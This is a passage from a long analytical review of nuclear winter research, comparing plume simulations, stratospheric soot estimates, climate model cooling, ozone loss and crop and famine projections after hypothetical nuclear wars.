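A little moisture slightly reduced the amount of smoke at height, because it produced some rain that dragged smoke down without adding much lift. More moisture increased the amount. In dry air, raising the wind speed above the lowest 2 km from 2.5 to 5 metres per second cut the share of smoke above 9 km from 11.7% to 0.7%. The gentle ground-level breeze that Los Alamos had cited in its defence therefore does not settle the question about wind.

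When the group doubled the fire's radius to 4 km, more smoke in total reached the upper atmosphere, but at 75% humidity the share rising above 12 km fell from 13.6% to 5.6%. So bigger weapons would not necessarily send a larger fraction of their smoke that high.

Neither group simulated everything that matters. The Colorado group's simulated fire burned logging debris, used up most of its fuel within minutes and never became a firestorm. The Berkeley group's fire was steadier, but the simulation left out the soot's effect on the cloud and its removal by rain. In a 1988 simulation, a dry plume did reach the stratosphere, and the Berkeley researchers could not explain why. Still, in most of the simulations a dry plume falls short, so the low Los Alamos figure is a poor guide to a fire in humid air.

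### How much fuel, and how fast does it burn?

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which also designs American nuclear weapons. It simulated the same war between India and Pakistan, with moisture in the air and different amounts of fuel. When the fires burned 1 g/cm² of fuel, weather quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not respond. When they burned 16 g/cm² and behaved like the great city fires of the Second World War, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet. Without latent heat, which moisture releases as it condenses, the soot settled at about 8 km instead of 15 km.

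The lower figure is close to that of the Atlanta district, and the higher one is close to that of Hamburg in 1943. The average American city is nearer the lower figure, but some city centres exceed the higher one. According to the National Academies committee, the Livermore results change gradually with the heat of the fire. Fires whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 km had a negligible effect, and hotter fires put more and more smoke into the upper troposphere.

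Smoke from 1 g/cm² of fuel stayed low in Livermore's simulation, while smoke from 0.91 g/cm² rose to 12 km in Berkeley's, most likely because Berkeley's fire burned faster. Berkeley assumed that most of the fuel burned in about an hour, which gives off roughly 40 kilowatts per square metre. Livermore's weakest fire gave off only 10, and at that rate the same fuel would last about four hours. Simulations from 1986 also fit this explanation. A fire of 14 kilowatts per square metre sent most of its smoke to between 3 and 5 km, while one of 89 kilowatts sent it to just under 11 km.

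| Simulation | Fuel load (g/cm²) | Air | Where the smoke went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2018 | 0.91 | dry | about 6% in the stratosphere |
| Los Alamos, 2019 | 72.62 | dry | about 6% in the stratosphere |
| Livermore, 2020 | 1 | moist | stayed low and soon washed out |
| Livermore, 2020 | 16 | moist | reached the stratosphere |
| Colorado, 2021 | 1.3 | 75% humidity | 14% above 12 km |
| Berkeley, 2022 | 0.91 | dry | settled at about 5 km |
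| Berkeley, 2022 | 0.91 | 70% humidity | rose to about 12 km |

Much of the original dispute is about inputs to the simulations. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compares Los Alamos with the group that includes Robock and Toon, and traces their opposite conclusions to how they treated the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expected. Better maps of cities could settle how much fuel they contain, and weather records show how humid and windy a given city usually is. Los Alamos also left latent heat out of its simulation. Whether that is acceptable is a question of physics, and later work has mostly shown that it isn't.

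Los Alamos may still be right about how a city burns after a nuclear blast. Even if the city holds plenty of fuel, collapsed concrete could bury most of it, and the fire could smoulder for days without ever giving off enough heat to lift its smoke very high. Robock's side has good evidence that damp air can carry smoke from a fierce fire into the stratosphere, but much weaker evidence that a modern concrete city would burn that fiercely.

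### What rain and sunlight do to the soot

Rain is the least understood part of the plume's rise. Livermore's plume model removed no soot, so the climate model started with all of it. Fresh soot repels water, which makes it a poor seed for cloud droplets, and a strong plume reaches its full height in minutes to hours. This supports the idea that much of the soot could pass through the cloud that the plume forms. But droplets can also pick up particles by colliding with them, and some measurements suggest that deep thunderclouds remove particles efficiently.

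As soot ages, it also picks up coatings of organic compounds and sulphates that attract water. In one set of measurements on wildfire smoke, this took about a day. If smoke stalls at 8 or 9 km, rain and snow can remove it more easily as time passes. In normal conditions, rain and snow remove 60 to 85% of the soot that leaves the atmosphere, but no one has measured how well they remove soot from a nuclear fire.

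Some of the smoke that stalls below the stratosphere can still reach it by self-lofting. In climate simulations that Toon and colleagues published in 2019, smoke that started 3.5 to 7 km below the stratosphere rose into it. Smoke climbs faster when more of it is soot, because soot absorbs far more sunlight than the organic particles that make up most of the smoke from a forest fire. Some simulations of nuclear war have treated the smoke as pure soot. The National Academies committee warned that pure soot rises extremely fast and to greater heights, which makes it last longer. Smoke from a burning city would probably also contain a good deal of organic material, so these simulations may overstate how high the smoke would rise and how long it would last.

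### What wildfires have shown

Satellites have tracked smoke from very large wildfires as it entered the stratosphere and kept rising. In the best-studied case, the Australian fire season of 2019–20, sunlight lifted some of the smoke from 14 km to 30 km between January and March 2020, and a little of it reached 35 km. Smoke from smaller fires in the Pacific Northwest in 2017 also kept rising for months. This self-lofting happens even when the smoke contains very little soot. Simulations match the Australian plume best if soot made up only 2 to 2.5% of it.

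The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate what share of smoke reaches the stratosphere. From satellite measurements of carbon gases, it calculated that the fires gave off about 7.5 Tg of smoke particles, give or take 5 Tg. Three research groups had estimated the amount that reached the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg, an average of 1.1 Tg. The committee put the share at 28%, give or take 27 percentage points.

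Even that central figure may be high, since dividing 1.1 by 7.5 gives only 15%. The committee instead drew many random values from the uncertain ranges for both quantities and averaged the ratios. Draws in which the fires gave off very little smoke produced very large ratios, which pulled the average up. If smoke from burning cities behaved like the Australian smoke, 15 to 28% of the 75 Tg from the war between the United States and Russia would reach the stratosphere, or roughly 11 to 21 Tg.

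The Australian fires did not cause anything like a nuclear winter, but this is not much evidence against the theory, because they put so little soot into the stratosphere. If soot made up 2.5% of the 1.1 Tg, the fires put less than 0.03 Tg of soot there, under a hundredth of the 5 Tg in the simulated war between India and Pakistan.

City fires could send a larger share of their smoke into the stratosphere than forest fires do. A dense city can hold ten times as much fuel per square metre as a dense forest. A nuclear explosion also ignites a wide area almost at once, while a wildfire usually burns along a front. Smoke from a wide, compact fire mixes with less cool air as it rises. City smoke probably contains more soot too, so sunlight would lift it faster.

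There are also reasons to expect a smaller share. In their 2019 reply, the Los Alamos researchers pointed out that wildfires that create their own thunderclouds are exceptional, and that nobody has shown that city fires would behave like them. Even in Australia, some fires never formed such clouds. Fires in suburbs with little fuel, or in collapsed buildings that burn slowly, might not form them either. Wildfires also produce these clouds only when the air a few kilometres up is moist enough, and the air above a city may be too dry on the day of an attack.

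Direct evidence from burning cities is scarce. One later estimate put the top of the Hamburg smoke plume at 9 to 12 km, near the bottom of the stratosphere. A photograph shows the smoke over Hiroshima about three hours after the bomb, but the height of the smoke is uncertain. Neither case shows how much soot was at the top of the plume, which is a necessary input for climate models.

### Does either side have an interest in the answer?

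People on each side have reasons to suspect the other. Los Alamos designed the first nuclear weapons and still does weapons research. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, helped pay for the 2018 study. Large arsenals are harder to justify if nuclear winter is a serious risk, so people at a weapons laboratory might prefer to find that the risk is not serious.

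Robock and his colleagues campaign openly on nuclear policy. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026), an article in *Physics Today*, calls on Congress to make the Pentagon include climate effects in its nuclear planning. It also presents the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 100 countries have joined, as a way to disarm. A finding that even a small war could cause famine far away would help their campaign.

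But it is not obvious whose interests each result would serve. Ossoff (2016) found that disarmament advocates use the research to argue that nuclear weapons are morally unacceptable, while other analysts think the same results make deterrence more important, because they see deterrence as a proven way to prevent war. The French and Russian governments have dismissed the studies as inconclusive or nothing new. Some American strategists worry that too much attention to the humanitarian effects could weaken deterrence by suggesting that the United States would hold back its weapons to protect the climate.

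Funding alone does not explain the pattern of results either. Livermore is also a weapons laboratory with money from the same agency, and in its simulations soot reached the stratosphere when there was enough fuel. The Berkeley researchers, who had a grant from the National Science Foundation, supported Robock's group on moisture. Toon and Bardeen co-wrote the Colorado study, so it is less independent than it may look, but it used an open-source weather model that other researchers can run.

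Bias could still affect which cases people choose to study. Los Alamos picked a suburb with little fuel and dry air, and did not archive the heat values others needed to repeat the work. Toon's group modeled strikes on the densest parts of cities and assumed all the fuel burned. Each group's choices push its answer in the direction its critics would expect. Publishing the inputs and running several models on the same inputs would do more to resolve the disagreement than arguing about motives.

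### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee concluded that a war that starts many large fires may spread particles through the stratosphere worldwide for a long time, and that fewer or weaker fires may have only regional effects. Different reasonable assumptions about the particles can lead to very different predictions for the same war. The committee's conclusion is weaker than either side's, and supports neither the view that Los Alamos has ruled out nuclear winter nor the assumption that four-fifths of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

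The committee was more definite that the problem is a lack of reliable information about the fire: how large it is, how long it lasts, and how much heat, water and smoke it gives off from minute to minute. Fire models can't yet supply this for a damaged city. Given this information, existing atmospheric models can predict the height of a plume fairly well if they have fine enough detail and include moisture. The committee also wanted researchers to test their plume models against wildfires that produced thunderclouds, and to try a wide range of conditions instead of concentrating on a few war scenarios.

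Robock, Xia and Mian think the report settles more than this: that a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, and that the remaining question is how to model them better. That is fair if "could" means only that severe effects are possible. But they also name the fuel in cities and the behaviour of the fires as a key unknown, which is close to what Los Alamos has argued. The two sides agree more on what to study next than their published exchanges suggest.

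The committee mainly recommended model intercomparison projects, in which several research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. Climate scientists have done this for decades to learn which differences come from the models and which from the assumptions. For nuclear war, the projects would form a chain, starting with fire researchers, who would agree on a low and a high estimate of the heat and smoke from a burning city. Plume modellers would run both and produce low and high estimates of the soot at each height, which climate modellers would use as their starting point. If the groups at Los Alamos, Livermore and Colorado all simulated the same city in the same weather, they could see how much of their disagreement remained.

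The committee wanted American agencies to support the comparison, but in August 2026 Robock and colleagues wrote that no money for this research was available from the main federal agencies, including some that had supported related climate work before.

The next broad review may come from a UN panel due to report in 2027. The General Assembly voted by a large majority in December 2024 to set up the panel, partly because of work by researchers at Princeton and by the scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its study is the first of its kind by the UN in 35 years and covers climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy.

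## How far would the climate cool, and for how long?

The last section's estimates of stratospheric soot from a war between the United States and Russia ranged from under 5 Tg to about 60 Tg. Climate modellers have simulated the effects of about 1 Tg to 150 Tg.

### Why the darkening levels off

Spread evenly over the Earth, 150 Tg of soot comes to only 0.3 grams per square metre. But fine soot blocks light very well. In the simulations of Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, one gram intercepts as much light as an opaque sheet of about 9.7 square metres. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is then:

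share = e^(−9.7 × grams of soot per square metre)

The optical depth is 9.7 times the grams of soot above each square metre. It is about 0.1 for 5 Tg of soot, which lets 91% of the direct sunlight through, and about 2.9 for 150 Tg, which lets through only 6%.

Each extra teragram of soot blocks less light than the one before, because less light is left to block. The first 50 Tg blocks 61% of direct sunlight, the next 50 Tg another 24%, and the 50 Tg after that another 9%. Total daylight falls by less, because the soot scatters some of the light it intercepts, and some of that scattered light still reaches the ground.

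The National Academies committee compared the published simulations and found that each teragram (Tg) of soot in the stratosphere, up to about 5 Tg, reduces sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square metre, from a normal level of about 160. Beyond that, the reduction grows more slowly, and the committee's fitted curve for it levels off at about 123 watts per square metre. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, one of the largest of the last century, caused a peak reduction of about 4 watts per square metre.

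With 150 Tg of soot, the part of the stratosphere that holds most of the ozone layer is more than 100 °C warmer than normal for about three years. The soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot as high as 80 km. Winds spread the soot over most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week, and it starts to reach the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks.

### Cold land, slow oceans and less rain

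Land cools within weeks because only a thin layer of soil has to lose its heat. That layer stores about as much heat as 1 metre of seawater, while wind and currents keep nearly 70 metres of the upper ocean mixed. The upper ocean therefore takes about a decade to adjust, which slows first the cooling and then the recovery. The first year is the darkest, but the global average temperature is lowest two to four years after the war.

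Two feedbacks deepen the cold. Snow and sea ice spread and reflect more sunlight, and colder air holds less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Modellers understand both feedbacks fairly well but are much less sure how clouds would respond.

The deep ocean recovers last. In one simulation with 5 Tg of soot, the top 100 metres of the sea cooled by up to 0.6 °C and stayed cool for at least ten years, and the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years. With 150 Tg, the surface took decades to recover and the deep ocean hundreds of years. All of these results come from a single family of models. The committee saw no sign of runaway cooling in simulations of up to 150 Tg, though some researchers have suggested that a very large injection of soot could set off an ice age lasting about a century.

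Rainfall drops because less water evaporates from a dark, cold surface. The soot also warms the air high up while the ground cools, and warm air above cold air holds down the rising currents that produce rain. The summer monsoon is especially vulnerable because it depends on land heating faster than the sea and drawing in moist air, and under the soot the land cools faster than the sea. In the newer of the two 150 Tg simulations, the Asian summer monsoon fails for at least seven years. A few dry regions, including the Sahara, get more rain than usual.

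### Results by amount of soot

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) covers the middle of the range. It estimates that 250 weapons exploding over Indian and Pakistani cities would produce 16, 27 or 37 Tg of soot for yields of 15, 50 or 100 kilotons each, respectively.

| Soot injected | Loss of sunlight at the ground | Global cooling at its worst | Loss of rain at its worst | Coldest point | Recovery |
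|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tg | about 1% | about 0.3 °C | 1 to 2% | years 2 to 4 | about 7 years |
| 5 Tg | about 6% | 1.2 to 1.6 °C | 5 to 10% | years 2 to 4 | about 10 years, longer for the oceans |
| 16 to 37 Tg | 20 to 35% | 2 to 5 °C | 15 to 30% | about year 3 | more than 10 years |
| 150 Tg | 60 to 75% | about 9 °C | 47 to 58% | about year 2 | sunlight after 10 years, still 0.5 to 1 °C too cold after 15 |

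The figures for 1 Tg are the 5 Tg figures divided by five. The committee considered this kind of scaling reasonable for small amounts of soot. But 150 Tg, which is 30 times as much soot as 5 Tg, causes only six or seven times as much cooling.

### How far do the models agree?

By 2019 only two detailed climate models had simulated the 150 Tg case. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) used NASA's ModelE, which divided the atmosphere into 23 layers up to 80 km. Coupe and colleagues repeated the case in WACCM4, a newer American model with 66 layers up to 140 km.

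A year after the war, global temperatures in the two models were within 0.2 °C of each other. WACCM4 was then 1 to 2 °C colder from the second year to the fifth, and warmer from the seventh year on. Rainfall also dropped more in WACCM4, by 58% at the worst point compared with 47% in the other model.

The main difference is how long the soot lasts. In ModelE every particle had a fixed radius of 0.1 micrometres. In WACCM4 the particles stuck together, grew to more than ten times that size and fell faster. The soot took 3.5 years to drop to 37% of its starting amount in WACCM4, compared with 4.6 years in ModelE. After ten years less than 2 Tg was left in WACCM4, while 19 Tg remained in ModelE. WACCM4's soot also absorbed more than twice as much light per gram, which helps explain why its early years were colder.

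The two models agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because Robock worked on both studies and both started with 150 Tg of soot already high in the atmosphere. ModelE had at least been tested successfully against real events. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007) reports that the model reproduced the climate's response to the 1912 Katmai eruption in Alaska, and that volcanic particles stayed in its stratosphere for about as long as they do in reality.

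WACCM4 also left out the organic material in city smoke. In one study, adding 15 Tg of organic particles to 5 Tg of soot increased the loss of sunlight in the first year by about 20%. In another, the increase was about 75%. Organic particles also make the smoke clump and fall out sooner, so they could make the cooling deeper but shorter.

Models disagree more about how long smaller amounts of soot last. The time for 5 Tg of soot to fall to 37% of its initial amount ranges from two or three years in the Livermore laboratory's model to 8.7 years in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014).

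#### The Exeter study

Robock and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that several other modelling groups had simulated close to 5 Tg of smoke and found similar results. One of these groups, at the University of Exeter, used Britain's main climate model to simulate a war at the border between Ukraine and Russia that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*). In the first year, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C on average, Russia by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. The disruption lasted about six years, according to the university's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

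This is useful support for the 5 Tg row of the table, because the model is British and the team is separate from Robock's and Toon's. But a war with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, as described, would produce far less than 5 Tg of soot. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates that the whole border region, with about 30 million people, holds 210 to 450 Tg of burnable material. If 2% of what burns becomes soot, 5 Tg of soot requires 250 Tg of fuel, which is more than half of the burnable material in the region. A hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's would cover about 0.2% of the region's area.

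#### The Canadian study

A study posted in December 2025 fits the table much less well. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, injected 12, 16, 20 or 24 Tg over the United States and Russia in the first week of January. They used CanESM5, a Canadian model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. They ran the 20 Tg case 15 times from different starting years, ran the other cases three times each, and followed every run for 20 years. The average changes in global surface temperature were:

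| Period | 12 Tg | 24 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| January and February, first year | −0.39 °C | −0.60 °C |
| June to August, first year | +0.36 °C | −0.10 °C |
| Years 6 to 15 | −0.17 °C | −0.62 °C |

With 20 Tg of soot, parts of the northern continents were about 8 °C colder than normal in the first two months. By the first summer, some land areas were warmer than normal because much of the soot was still low in the atmosphere, where it heated the air, and the air radiated heat down to the ground. The warming was strongest in dry places with pale surfaces, such as Tibet and western North America, so it would do little to help crops. Rainfall stayed below normal throughout.

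The later cooling is also far smaller than the 2 °C or more that Toon's group found for 16 Tg. More than two-thirds of the soot disappeared in the first year, compared with less than a third in most earlier studies. Doubling the injection from 12 to 24 Tg put 2.6 times as much soot above 15 km and made the later cooling 3.6 times as strong. Thicker smoke absorbs more heat and rises higher, so in this range the cooling grows faster than the amount of soot.

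The Canadian figures are probably too low. The model has few layers in the stratosphere and stops at around 50 km. It also treats even fresh soot as water-attracting, so rain removes it too easily. The simulation starts in January, when weak winter sunlight lifts the smoke more slowly. Even so, the gap is too wide to ignore, and it falls in the range of soot that seemed most plausible for a large war in the last two sections. Between 10 and 25 Tg of soot could cool the climate by anything from under 1 °C to several degrees.

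The 150 Tg result depends less on these details. If half of that soot washed out early, the remaining 75 Tg would still block about three-quarters of the direct sunlight. But no independent group has confirmed the result, and the Canadian model became unstable above about 40 Tg.

### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs about 90% of the sun's UV-B, the part of ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn and skin cancer. Soot thins the ozone layer mainly by heating it, because the reactions that destroy ozone run faster in warm air. Nitrogen oxides from the nuclear fireballs and water vapour that rises into the warmed stratosphere also destroy some ozone.

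Estimates of ozone loss from 5 Tg of soot differ by a factor of three, even among closely related models. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found a global loss of about 12%. Charles Bardeen's group found 25% in 2021, with recovery after about 12 years. In 2025 Simchan Yook and colleagues added chlorine and bromine from burning city materials, as well as chemical reactions on organic smoke particles, and found a loss of about 40%. In their simulation, ozone fell by about half over the northern mid-latitudes and by more than 80% over the Arctic.

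Wildfires give some reason to take the added chemistry seriously. The roughly 1 Tg of Australian smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2020 destroyed an estimated 3 to 5% of the ozone over the southern mid-latitudes, partly through reactions on organic particles that earlier nuclear war studies left out. If ozone loss rose in proportion to the amount of smoke, 5 Tg of such smoke would destroy 10 to 25%.

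Ozone loss also depends on where the smoke is released. Zhuo and colleagues found that 5 Tg of smoke from a war between India and Pakistan destroyed about as much ozone as 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia. Stratospheric air rises over the tropics and sinks nearer the poles, which may be why smoke released further south destroys more ozone per teragram.

After a very large war, ultraviolet light at the surface would first fall, then rise above normal. In Bardeen's simulation of 150 Tg of soot, the world eventually lost about 75% of its ozone, but at first the soot blocked ultraviolet along with the rest of the sunlight. UV-B at the surface dropped by about 90% within six months. By years 8 and 9, with most of the soot gone and the ozone layer still thin, it was about 40% above normal. The UV index, a measure of sunburn risk on which anything above 11 is extreme, exceeded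 35 in the tropics.

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bardeen and Yook simulations to estimate skin cancer deaths. The 5 Tg war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. The 150 Tg war would lead to about 15,800 fewer deaths over a century, because the years of darkness would outweigh the later rise in ultraviolet radiation. The estimates assume that people spend as much time outdoors as before and that nobody has died in the war or the famine.

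Skin cancer already kills about 72,000 people a year, so even the highest estimate of extra deaths over a century is only about equal to one year's current toll. The effect on crops could matter more. After a large war, the strongest ultraviolet light would arrive just as fields were becoming warm enough to plant again, and researchers have not yet worked out how much damage it would do.

### Where and when the cold would hurt food production

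Farmland would cool more than the global average. Land cools two to four times as much as the sea, and continental interiors cool more than coasts. In one simulation with 5 Tg of soot, most of the ocean surface cooled by 0.5 to 1 °C, and land in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere cooled by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Land between 30 and 60 degrees north, which includes most of the farmland of the United States, Europe and northern China, cooled by 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter.

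With 150 Tg of soot, the interiors of North America and Eurasia are at least 20 °C colder than normal for up to three summers. In the second summer, the average temperature is below freezing as far south as northern Texas. Coupe and colleagues measured the growing season as the longest run of days without a night frost. The season shrinks to under 50 days across much of the interior United States and most of Eastern Europe, and to under 25 days everywhere in Russia.

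Iowa, in the middle of the American maize belt, freezes within a week of the war, and over the next two years only one night stays above freezing. Ukraine does slightly better in the first summer but still has frequent frosts. In China only the southeast stays above freezing in summer. In this simulation, the United States and China, the countries most likely to lead in AI, would each lose most of their best grain land for at least two years.

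A few northern areas are warmer than normal for the first winter or two, because soot strengthens the winds around the Arctic, which carry Atlantic air towards Scandinavia and the seas north of Russia. This would not help farmers, since crops don't grow there in winter. Sea ice still expands overall, and after a large war it could close some ports that are now free of ice, making it harder to import food.

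The Southern Hemisphere would cool less. Soot from a northern war would take about two years to peak over the southern mid-latitudes, and some of it would fall out of the atmosphere before then. The south also has far more ocean, which would help keep temperatures up. Countries such as Australia and Argentina would probably have several months to prepare before the worst of the cold arrived. Much of the tropics would stay warm enough to farm, but drought could ruin crops there, especially in countries that depend on the monsoon.

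The season of the war affects the first harvest more than later ones. An earlier study of 5 Tg of smoke found that starting the war on 1 January or 15 May made little difference to the climate in the end. Cheung and colleagues doubt that this holds for 20 Tg over the United States and Russia, where much less sunlight is available to lift the smoke in January. A war in May would kill crops that northern farmers had just planted. A war in November would come after the harvest, leaving them with that year's grain and about six months until the next planting season.

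## How many people would starve?

More than 2 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, according to the best-known estimates. Both come from a 2022 study that calculated lost harvests and deaths for six amounts of soot. The toll depends mainly on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and whether countries keep trading food. With 47 Tg of soot, the world could still produce enough food for everyone to survive if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food evenly, but with 150 Tg even these measures would not be enough.

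### How crop models turn weather into yields

A crop model simulates a field from planting to harvest, usually day by day. It calculates how much light the leaves catch, how much sugar they can make at that day's temperature, and how much growth the plant loses to lack of water or nitrogen. It then divides the new growth among roots, stems, leaves and grain. Researchers run the model for each square on a map of the world's farmland, with normal weather and then with the weather after a nuclear war, and compare the harvests.

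Cold does much of its damage by slowing plants down. A crop ripens only after it has accumulated enough warmth, which modellers measure in degree-days:

degree-days gained in a day = the day's average temperature − the lowest temperature at which the crop develops

Maize grows only above about 10 °C. Suppose a variety needs 1,500 degree-days to ripen. In a summer that averages 20 °C, it gains 10 degree-days a day and ripens in 150 days. If the summer is 3 °C cooler, it gains 7 a day and needs 214 days. In much of the northern maize belt, autumn frost would kill it before it ripened, so a fairly small drop in temperature can destroy the whole crop. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) reports that cooling of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, New Zealand, by about 40 days, and that further south, in Southland, grain might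 never fully ripen.

Cold also slows photosynthesis, damages tissue and stunts roots. Dimmer light gives plants less energy. Soot scatters some of the light, and leaves use scattered light more efficiently than direct sun, but nobody knows how much of the loss this would make up for.

*A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020), one of the main studies of a small war, separated these effects for maize after a 5 Tg injection. Cooling alone cut world production by 5.0%, reduced sunlight cut it by 3.7%, reduced rain cut it by 2.5%, and a drop in the heat radiated from the atmosphere to the ground cut it by 0.9%. All four changes together cut production by 12.1%, the sum of the separate losses.

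### How much would harvests shrink?

Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six crop models on the 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan. To allow for good and bad years, they applied the cooling, dimming and drying to real weather from 1981 to 2009. They left India and Pakistan out of the results because the models cannot represent fallout, dead farm workers or wrecked roads.

Over the first five years, average production fell by 17% for soybeans, 13% for maize, 11% for wheat and 3% for rice. Rice fell least because most of it grows in the tropics and subtropics, where the cooling is mildest. The worst year was the fourth, when the four crops together provided 12.4% fewer calories than normal. The largest drop in United Nations records since 1961 was 4.6%, in 2012. If India and Pakistan also lost their entire harvests, the average world loss over five years would rise from 11% to 19%.

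The losses were much larger in the north. Maize production fell by 48% in Russia, 17% in the United States and Canada, 17% in Europe and 6% in China and East Asia. The models gave very similar results for maize and soybeans but not for wheat, for which the loss in the worst year ranged from 3% to 30%. Part of the disagreement arises because the models differ in how they handle winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, and its need for a cold spell before it can flower.

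*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) covered larger wars, but only for maize. It used a different model, Cycles, which tracks carbon and nitrogen moving between soil, plant and air. According to PreventionWeb, the team simulated 38,572 places. Annual maize production fell by 7% in the 5 Tg case and by 80% in the 150 Tg case, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

They then added the ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. It could reduce annual production by up to another 7%, with the most damage six to eight years after the war, so it would prolong a long famine but add little to the worst years. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview for the UN panel on nuclear war, says ultraviolet light seems to matter only in the most severe cases. Planting faster-ripening varieties as temperatures changed would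 raise maize production by about 10% over the recovery period, if farmers could get the seed.

#### Fertilizer and fuel

These studies model changes in the weather but assume that farming otherwise continues as normal. High yields also depend on fertilizer, pesticides and diesel, and a nuclear war could destroy the factories, power grids and ports that supply them. In 2024, another group used a statistical model to estimate how yields would change if industry stopped producing these inputs worldwide. In the model, yields of the four main crops fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, while some stocks of the inputs remained, and by more once those ran out. According to Jehn's overview, the loss could reach 70%.

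The losses from cold and from missing inputs partly overlap. If cold halves a harvest and missing inputs take 37% of what remains, the total loss is 68%, less than the 87% you get by adding the two. Where cold destroys nearly the whole harvest, missing fertilizer makes almost no difference.

Intensive farming suffers most from a loss of inputs, so the United States and Western Europe would be hurt more than much of Africa. A country whose factories and power grid survived could avoid much of this loss, provided it could still get the raw materials. Losing inputs is therefore a much bigger problem for an AI leader whose defences fail than for one whose defences work.

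#### Fish

The sea would cool and darken less than the land, so fisheries would lose less of their output than farms. Growth of the tiny plants that feed the rest of the ocean would drop by 3% with 5 Tg of soot and by 37% with 150 Tg. In 2020, fishery modellers estimated that the wild catch would fall by up to about 29% after a war between the United States and Russia.

Hungry countries would presumably try to catch more fish. The same modellers found that in seas that are already overfished, this could raise the catch by at most about 30% for a year or two, after which it would fall by up to 70%. Even a doubled catch would add little to the food supply, since wild sea fish provide only 0.5% of the world's calories and 3.5% of its protein.

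### From lost harvests to deaths

A group led from Rutgers University, which included Robock and Toon, wrote the 2022 famine study. They ran one crop model and one fishery model on the climate that their colleagues had simulated for 5, 16, 27, 37, 47 and 150 Tg of soot. They modelled maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and assumed that all other crops, from potatoes to fruit, would suffer the average loss of these four.

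World crop calories fell by 7% in the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, and by up to 50% with 47 Tg. With 150 Tg, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

The group next had to decide what would happen to farm animals. People eat most of the world's wheat and rice directly, but most maize and soybeans go to livestock, which turn only part of those calories into meat, milk and eggs. The study considers three responses:

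- Farmers keep their animals as before, and the animals get less feed because crops and pasture have shrunk.
- Farmers stop raising animals after the first year, and people eat half of the crops that would have been feed. The other half goes to waste.
- People eat half of the feed crops, and the remaining half keeps some animals alive.

The last of these saves the most people, and the group used it for its main estimates, so the study also produced higher death tolls than the headline numbers.

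The war starts on 15 May, and the group assumed that people finish all stored food by the end of that year. After that, people have only what their own country produces, because the group also assumed that all international food trade stops.

To get from calories to deaths, the group used a ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day, roughly what an underweight person needs to keep up normal activity. Each country gives the full ration to as many people as it can and nothing to anyone else. In a country that cannot feed everyone, this means:

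people without food = population × (1 − calories available per person ÷ 1,911)

If a country of 100 million people had 1,000 kilocalories per person per day, it could support about 52 million of them. The other 48 million would count as dead by the end of the second year. Adding up all the countries gives these totals:

| Soot | War | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year 2 |
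|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | India and Pakistan, 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
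| 150 Tg | United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

If people also ate all the food that households now throw away, the last figure would fall to 5.1 billion. The study used 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries it covered. The same share of today's population, roughly 8 billion, would be about 6 billion, the number Robock and colleagues gave in 2026.

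The claim that a war in South Asia would kill more than 2 billion people depends on the war being very large. In the 37 Tg case, India and Pakistan explode three-quarters of their roughly 330 warheads over cities, at 100 kilotons each. The 47 Tg case uses more warheads than the two countries have. The National Academies committee's version of this war would produce at most about 1 Tg of soot.

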